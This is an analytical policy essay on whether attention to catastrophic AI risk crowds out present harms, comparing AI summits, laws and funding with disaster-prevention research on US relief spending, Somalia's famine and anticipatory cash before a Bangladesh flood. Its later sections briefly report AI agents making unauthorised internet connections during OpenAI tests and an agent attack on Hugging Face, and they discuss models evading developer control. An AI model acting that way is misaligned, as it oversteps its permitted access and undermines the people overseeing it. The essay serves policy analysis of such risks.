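| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | People, planet and progress, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven working themes |

The Bletchley summit fits the distraction argument well. The 28 countries that signed its declaration agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Castro, *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*). The declaration also mentioned human rights, bias and privacy, but only one of the first day's four sessions on risk was about harm to society.

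Campaigners objected at the time. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Civil society attendees of the AI Safety Summit urge prioritising regulation* (2023), people who had attended asked governments to regulate well-established harms. Their communique, which the Center for Democracy & Technology also published as *Civil Society Communique* (2023), names software that sets workers' pay and systems that decide who gets social benefits. Amnesty International UK pointed out that a week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had promoted AI tools to "clamp down" on benefit fraud. The Dutch tax authority had used its model for a similar purpose, with terrible results.

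The British government answered that other international bodies and national laws were already dealing with bias and misinformation, and that a global summit should address dangers no country could handle alone. Swoboda and colleagues add that climate summits likewise focus on warming, though local air pollution also kills people.

A critic writing on PoliticsHome asked whether the summit was a distraction from the Council of Europe's planned, legally binding treaty on AI and human rights, and accused Britain and the United States of trying to exclude private companies from it. The summit did not stop the treaty, which both countries signed the day it opened for signature in September 2024. But the critic was right to worry about its contents, because the final text lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. Governments that resisted binding rules for business seem to have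 weakened the treaty, and they didn't need talk of extinction to do so.

The Seoul summit kept the focus on severe risks, and sixteen AI companies promised to define the level of risk at which they would not develop or release a model. The statement from the later Paris summit focused instead on inclusive and sustainable AI, including jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, and Britain complained that it included too little about national security.

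At the Paris AI summit, people concerned about catastrophe and people concerned about present harms both lost ground to governments that wanted investment and growth. If attention to catastrophe had been crowding out present harms, moving catastrophe down the agenda should have made room for them. But a human rights commentary in The Wire, an Indian news site, called the summit a lost opportunity. President Macron promoted France as an AI power without acknowledging harm to human rights, and the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, urged governments to deregulate. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has often warned of catastrophe, also called the summit a missed opportunity, because it had neglected the dangers of advanced AI.

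In another example that week, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on it, and fear of extinction played no visible part in the decision.

### What the British institute dropped

The best evidence that concern about future catastrophe has distracted a government body from present harms comes from the British AI Safety Institute. When the government set it up in 2023, its planned tests covered dangerous capabilities, loss of control and effects on society, including bias. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech" and would instead study the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

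A public body with limited staff explicitly gave up work on an existing harm to focus on larger possible ones. This case is evidence against the claim that such trade-offs never happen.

But the government did not drop all work on present harms. It also gave the institute a new team, shared with the Home Office, to study crimes that were already happening, including fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute stopped studying discrimination but kept studying harms that a police force or an intelligence agency would recognise. The choice also suited British diplomacy, since the Trump administration disliked government work on bias and misinformation. Worry about loss of control may have made the decision easier to defend, but it was probably not the main reason.

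How much the loss matters depends on what work stopped. Britain's equality and data protection laws still apply to software, and regulators enforce them. But these regulators lack the institute's early access to advanced models, so some tests that only the institute could easily run may no longer be done.

### Which harms the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act covers both existing harms and possible future ones in one law. It bans some uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or reading workers' emotions. It sets duties for high-risk uses, including software that decides who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice for those makers lists four they must always consider: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

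AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, praised the EU's draft AI Act in 2023 for its attention to immediate harms, in contrast to the Bletchley summit, but also saw loopholes in it. Lawmakers added duties for the most capable models late, after ChatGPT's release, and kept the older parts of the law. The added duties have applied since August 2025, ahead of the main duties for high-risk systems.

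American states have mostly addressed catastrophic risk and present harms in separate laws. California's frontier law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving something like a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and Illinois's frontier law also target severe harm from the largest developers' models.

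| Harm | EU AI Act | State frontier laws | Other state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of an advanced model | Covered | Covered | Rarely |
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Covered | Covered | Rarely |
| Discrimination in hiring | Covered | Not covered | Illinois bans it when employers use AI |
| Chatbots that endanger suicidal users | Partly | Not covered | California and New York require safeguards |

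A case like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would not count as a catastrophic risk under California law, even though officials ruined tens of thousands of families. The EU AI Act classifies software used to decide on such benefits as high-risk.

Separate laws on future and present AI harms do not have to compete. Two weeks after Newsom signed the frontier law in 2025, he signed one on companion chatbots, which requires their operators to have a plan for users who talk of suicide. The same day, he vetoed a bill to restrict employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, objecting that it was too broad and would burden businesses. There is little sign that the frontier law led to the veto, though lobbying by employers may have.

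### Where the money went

Funding would be the clearest measure of distraction, but nobody publishes complete figures for spending on future and present AI harms, and many grants support work on both. The available figures come mainly from funders' announcements.

Groups that work on present harms kept their funders when AI extinction risk became news. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, following a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Ford also renewed its support for DAIR with $1.1 million over two years. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. In October 2025 a group of ten, including several of the same foundations, pledged $500 million over five years for areas such as democracy, education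 and jobs.

Funding for work on catastrophic AI risk has also grown. Britain's AI Safety Institute began with £100 million, and in early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risk, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. Access Now, a digital rights group, argues that such money, much of it from a few billionaires, has produced many organisations that pull policy debates towards speculative risks. Well-funded groups plausibly get more meetings with officials. But many funders of safety research came to AI from causes such as malaria nets and pandemic research, and might otherwise have given their money to those. If so, funding safety research took money from those causes rather than from campaigns against biased software.

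Rising budgets for work on both future catastrophe and present harms are weak evidence against a trade-off, because both might have risen anyway as AI grew. They do rule out the simplest version of the claim, that work on present harms shrinks as fear of catastrophe grows.

### Can present harms delay preparation for larger ones?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks dismissing the larger risk is the more dangerous mistake. His rule, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He draws a comparison with hospitals, which treat many patients for heart attacks they turn out not to have because missing a real one is much worse. On this view, setting a catastrophic risk aside requires much stronger evidence than examining it.

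Price uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as a warning. Engineers said that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, while its engineers put the chance at about one in 100. Price suggests that even commercial aviation's accident rate, perhaps one serious accident in ten million flights, is only a crude upper limit for the risk people should accept from AI that might end humanity.

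Price's rule is sound as an answer to *Nature*, which had dismissed the danger without assembling comparable expertise, but it is less useful for dividing a budget. Under the rule, officials should take a danger seriously. This works best when doing so takes little away from other work, as with one more medical test. Critics who make the distraction argument say that it takes a great deal away. Price thinks that governments should work on both kinds of risk together.

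California shows how concern about other AI harms might draw attention away from catastrophic risk. Newsom vetoed the first catastrophic-risk bill in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest models, though smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. The 2025 law asked less of developers. It relies mostly on disclosure, while the vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Technology companies had lobbied hard against the first bill, and Newsom also said it could hold back innovation, so concern about other harms may have been more of a justification than a cause.

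Trippenbach and colleagues, who recommend campaigning on jobs and children, see a similar danger in their own strategy. A campaign about chatbots and suicide might lead to independent audits and safety tests before release, which would also help against catastrophe. It might instead end with an age limit that satisfies parents and leaves the most capable models untouched. Nobody has measured which happens more often, and the Zurich experiments tested only whether attention to future catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, not the reverse.

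The answer depends largely on whether the same measures help with both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that solving today's problems with AI could help prevent extinction. That is plausible for incident reporting, outside audits and whistleblower protection. In the Hugging Face case, better monitoring would have protected a company from an existing harm, and the same monitoring would be needed to notice a loss of control. Better monitoring would not have helped the Dutch families, who needed a fairer law and someone in the tax authority willing to listen to them.

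## Why do governments pay for relief more readily than for prevention?

Monitoring AI agents before they do damage is a form of prevention, and governments tend to underfund prevention even for dangers they know well. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that between 1985 and 2004 the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparing for disasters. Natural disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year.

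The gap between relief and preparedness spending grew. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents, and most of that went to fire departments, largely to prepare for terrorism.

### What voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters were partly responsible. They sorted federal spending in more than 3,000 counties into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control, and compared it with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They followed each county over time, so a county that often floods or always votes Republican does not distort the result. They also removed the effects of anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

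Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, but the researchers detected no such reward for preparedness spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. The researchers separately estimated that a 1 per cent rise in relief nationally would cost about $122 million and win about 4,500 votes, or roughly $27,000 per vote.

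Even relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Clearing debris for a whole town had no measurable effect on votes. Voters may be ignoring shared benefits in general rather than prevention in particular, but the study cannot settle this because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals.

Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. When the government had spent 1 per cent more on it over the previous two election cycles, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105 per cent lower. Nationally, that extra 1 per cent cost $6.7 million and prevented $49.4 million of damage, or more than $7 for each dollar spent. Including damage prevented in later years, and allowing for interest and wear on flood defences, the researchers estimated the return at about $15 per dollar.

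Other researchers often quote the $15 estimate, but its published margin of error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average for past projects, and the next project might achieve less if officials had already paid for the most urgent ones. Still, even $3 would be a good return, and the estimate counts only avoided damage to property and crops, not lives saved.

### Impatience or distrust?

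Voters might prefer relief because they doubt that policies with delayed benefits will deliver them. In *Why do citizens discount the future*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found in an experiment that people supported a policy less when its benefits came later, mainly because they doubted that it would still work as promised after many years or that later politicians would stick to it. They found little sign of simple impatience.

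Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, argue that people who pay now for a later benefit must rely on politicians who may change their minds or pursue other aims. Public support therefore depends partly on whether institutions make the promised benefit believable. In a newer experiment, *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification*, Christensen and Rapeli (2021) asked people to judge policies whose rewards might arrive only after several elections, and found only a slight preference for sooner rewards.

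If distrust is the main problem, stronger warnings about a future danger may not help much. A government could do more by putting money in a protected fund or having an independent body spend it.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute that voters undervalue prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 per cent wanted relief first. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

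The researchers also asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and in others the governor had refused. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

People can easily support prevention in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues looked for real votes. They found 11 statewide referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of the 11 (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of legislature-referred referendums in general. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and some of the votes followed a disaster.

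The two studies may both be right. Everyone in the survey learned what the governor had spent, but outside a survey, few voters hear that officials have strengthened a levee. They are more likely to hear about relief because it follows an event already in the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. Politicians who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, so voters don't get the chance to reward it.

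Both studies discuss a 2006 vote in California, in which 64 per cent of voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In January 2005 experts had described the risk of flooding in the state's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. Gilens and colleagues count the vote as support for prevention, while Healy and Malhotra stress that it took a disaster elsewhere to produce that support.

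Interest in prevention can fade quickly even where the disaster happened. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain such a large fall.

### The warnings before Somalia's famine

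American voters cannot explain why international donors were slow to act in Somalia. Two organisations monitored hunger there: FEWS NET, a famine warning network funded by the United States, and a unit managed by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) records that the two issued warnings throughout the 11 months before the UN declared a famine:

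- In August 2010, FEWS NET warned of a coming food crisis in the region.
- Over the following months, analysts called for substantial aid and large-scale planning, and warned that poor rains from April to June would cause an extreme crisis.
- In March 2011, they warned that famine was possible if those rains failed.
- As the season went on, they reported that the worst case was happening.
- On 20 July 2011, the UN declared famine in parts of southern Somalia.

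Chatham House's *Managing Famine Risk* compares these warnings with the money donors gave. According to PreventionWeb's *Aid policy*, substantial funding began to arrive only after the UN declared a famine. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* likewise finds that agencies did not expand their work until then, which was "by definition, too late" because the UN declares a famine only after many people have died.

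A 2013 study for FEWS NET and the Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that there were about 258,000 excess deaths in Somalia between October 2010 and April 2012. UN agencies have since said that about half of these deaths occurred before famine was declared, which would be close to 130,000.

*Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) describes a humanitarian system that "remained dormant" while warnings accumulated, although early help could have protected people's livelihoods before they became destitute. A better forecast would probably have made little difference. Rob Bailey, who led the Chatham House research, said that earlier studies had concentrated on technical problems such as the quality of warnings.

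War was also a major obstacle. Seal and Bailey (2013) conclude in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* that it was the main factor that turned a food crisis caused by drought into a famine. They argue that agencies can respond to a warning in time only if they are in the country, can reach the people in need, and have legal protection and enough money, staff and supplies. Al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group that controlled much of the south, had forced out many agencies. Others feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism law if any of their aid reached the group.

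So part of the delay came from being unable to act. But the war was still going on when donors sent large sums, so it cannot explain why they waited for the declaration. Donors had a specific forecast, from an experienced warning service, of a familiar disaster only months away. AI researchers who warn of loss of control have none of these advantages.

Waiting for a disaster does not guarantee money either. The Feinstein International Center's page *The Somalia Famine of 2011-2012* summarises a study of famine declarations since 2011, which found little evidence, with one exception, that the declarations increased funding rapidly.

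### Cash before a flood

Some aid agencies now use anticipatory action, which means releasing aid when a disaster is forecast, before it strikes. They agree in advance which forecast will trigger the aid, who will receive it and who will pay, so nobody has to launch an appeal or persuade a minister when the forecast comes.

In July 2020, the World Food Programme (WFP) used forecasts to release money from a UN emergency fund ahead of a flood in Bangladesh. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes two triggers based on a gauge on the Jamuna River. The first was met on 4 July, when forecasters put the chance of a severe flood within about ten days above 50 per cent, and WFP began checking its lists of poor households by phone. The second released the money on 11 July, when a five-day forecast put the river above 20.35 metres, which was 0.85 metres over the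 official danger level.

WFP sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to each of 23,434 households. It sent the money to more than half of them on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the gauge. After the previous year's flood, cash from the same UN fund had reached people about 100 days after the peak. The 2020 flood was one of the longest and most severe in decades.

There was no time to assign the money at random, but the rush created a comparison group. WFP used only one mobile payment company, so households on the same lists without a working account at that company received nothing. Ten to 12 weeks later, researchers phoned 6,803 households selected for the cash and 2,235 that had missed out.

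| Outcome | No early cash | Early cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | about 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | about 21% |
| Adults went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | about 11% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | about 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The cash had no clear effect on adults' diets three months later, or on how much households borrowed. The large difference in going without food comes from a smaller survey in December, in which people recalled what had happened in July. The two groups were alike in most ways the researchers could check, though people who received cash had slightly more schooling. The researchers had no data on income or wealth before the flood, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

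The study mainly compares early cash with no cash, so it shows that the money helped but is weaker evidence that sending it later would have helped less. Pople and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that acting even one day earlier near the peak improved people's welfare, but the published abstract does not repeat this.

A smaller Red Crescent evaluation of the same flood, Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods*, comes closer to comparing early with late help, because its comparison households received the usual aid afterwards. It covers 222 households that received cash about two weeks before the flood peaked and 222 that did not. Of the households that received the cash, 27 per cent evacuated adults, compared with 11 per cent of the others. They also lost 9 per cent of their cattle, while the others lost 22 per cent.

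But 97 per cent of the households with early cash said that an adult had been unable to work for a time because of the flood, compared with 86 per cent of the others. The researchers could not explain this. The survey took place nearly six months after the flood, and they suspected that people's memories were unreliable.

### Which of these conditions does AI policy meet?

WFP acted quickly because it had a trigger agreed beforehand, money already committed and a forecast with a good record. Neither study tested these conditions separately, but the Somalia case suggests that a good forecast is not enough without the other two.

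| Condition | Bangladesh, 2020 | Somalia, 2010–11 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger agreed beforehand | A forecast river level | No binding trigger | Partly: some legal and company thresholds |
| Money or powers committed | A UN emergency fund | Too little before the declaration | Partly: some legal powers, but little that takes effect automatically |
| Forecast with a track record | Yes | Yes | No |

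The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its maker used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, which triggers extra duties for the maker. The amount of computing is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The European Commission can also ask a company to restrict or recall a model and fine it for refusing, but officials have to decide case by case.

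The thresholds that AI companies promised at the Seoul summit are closer to a danger level on a river, because they concern what a model can do. However, the companies set the thresholds, run most of the tests and bear the cost of stopping. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A flood trigger would be much less useful if the paying agency could raise the danger level as the water approached.

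Forecasting is the hardest condition to meet. Hydrologists have often checked their forecasts against the river a few days later, but nobody can yet check a forecast of catastrophic loss of control this way. Even so, an AI trigger need not depend on the probability of catastrophe. WFP used the height of the water as its trigger, rather than a prediction of how many people would go hungry. People could measure the water, and it usually rose before the harm occurred.

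Regulators could choose a similar early sign for AI. For example, they could require a developer to stop a test as soon as an agent makes an unauthorised connection to the internet, and to restart only after an outside examiner has checked the controls. OpenAI staff noticed some unauthorised access in May 2026. If such a rule had covered those tests, it would have required action two months before the attack on Hugging Face, whether or not anyone agreed on the odds of extinction.

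False alarms would do more harm with AI than with floods, though. If the Jamuna had not flooded, poor families would still have had money for two weeks' food, so little would have been wasted. A developer that stops a test unnecessarily loses time to its competitors. Developers will therefore press for high thresholds, and governments may have to accept some unnecessary delays if they want to catch real dangers early.

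### What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

The summer's incidents offer a test of whether governments wait for something to happen. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. By early October, the main government responses were these:

- **By 11 September:** Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).
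- **25 September:** After President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).
- **29 September:** Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).
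- **30 September:** An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Reuters reported this in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).
- **4 October:** Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

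Governments seem to have waited for an incident and then acted within weeks. This is clearly true of Hawley's inquiry, because it concerned the attack itself, but it is less certain in the other cases.

The trade commission's investigation is the best example of why relying on dates can mislead. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Only the public confirmation came afterwards. The attack therefore cannot have caused the investigation, though it may have influenced its direction.

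The channel with China also had a precedent in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks. The incidents may have made a channel for emergencies seem more useful, but the two presidents might have agreed on something similar anyway. The accord came 17 days after Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for AI companies to slow down. That call, pressure from Congress and the attack could all have contributed, and we can't tell from the dates which of them did. Records of what officials were planning in June would be much better evidence.

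The responses were also modest. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A channel for discussing incidents does not by itself prevent them. In mid-September Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In Britain, a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI bill on 14 September, but the government's update a week earlier had not listed a bill on the most advanced models.

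Some policy even moved away from prevention. On 27 July, 11 days after Hugging Face's announcement, a European law took effect that postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Lawmakers had agreed on the delay before the attack became public, and it still went ahead afterward.

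Governments had also acted on severe AI risks before the summer. The EU had imposed duties on the makers of the most capable models, and California and New York had passed frontier AI laws. These laws offered far from complete protection, but lawmakers passed them without waiting for AI agents to break into another company.

### When governments acted first

The best-known case of early action is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Countries signed a first treaty in Vienna in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed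 to cut the main CFCs by half, although scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole.

Protecting the ozone layer is only partly an example of governments acting without an event to prompt them, because the discovery of the ozone hole frightened people and probably helped the negotiators in Montreal. But the American ban on CFC aerosols and the Vienna treaty came before the discovery, and most of the skin cancers that governments hoped to prevent were still decades away.

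CFCs were an easier problem than AI. A few companies made them, and chemists could develop substitutes for most uses. Scientists could measure the ozone layer from the ground and from satellites, so governments could see whether it was recovering. The Montreal Protocol requires regular scientific reviews and lets countries tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. AI policy could copy this procedure, even though AI's dangers are harder to measure.

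Genetic engineering is another example. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss safeguards, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, although nobody was known to have fallen ill from such an organism. Officials later relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience and the worst fears did not come true.

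The biologists had asked for limits on their own work, and the government could enforce the rules by withholding grants. It has much less of this power over AI companies, which fund most of their research privately.
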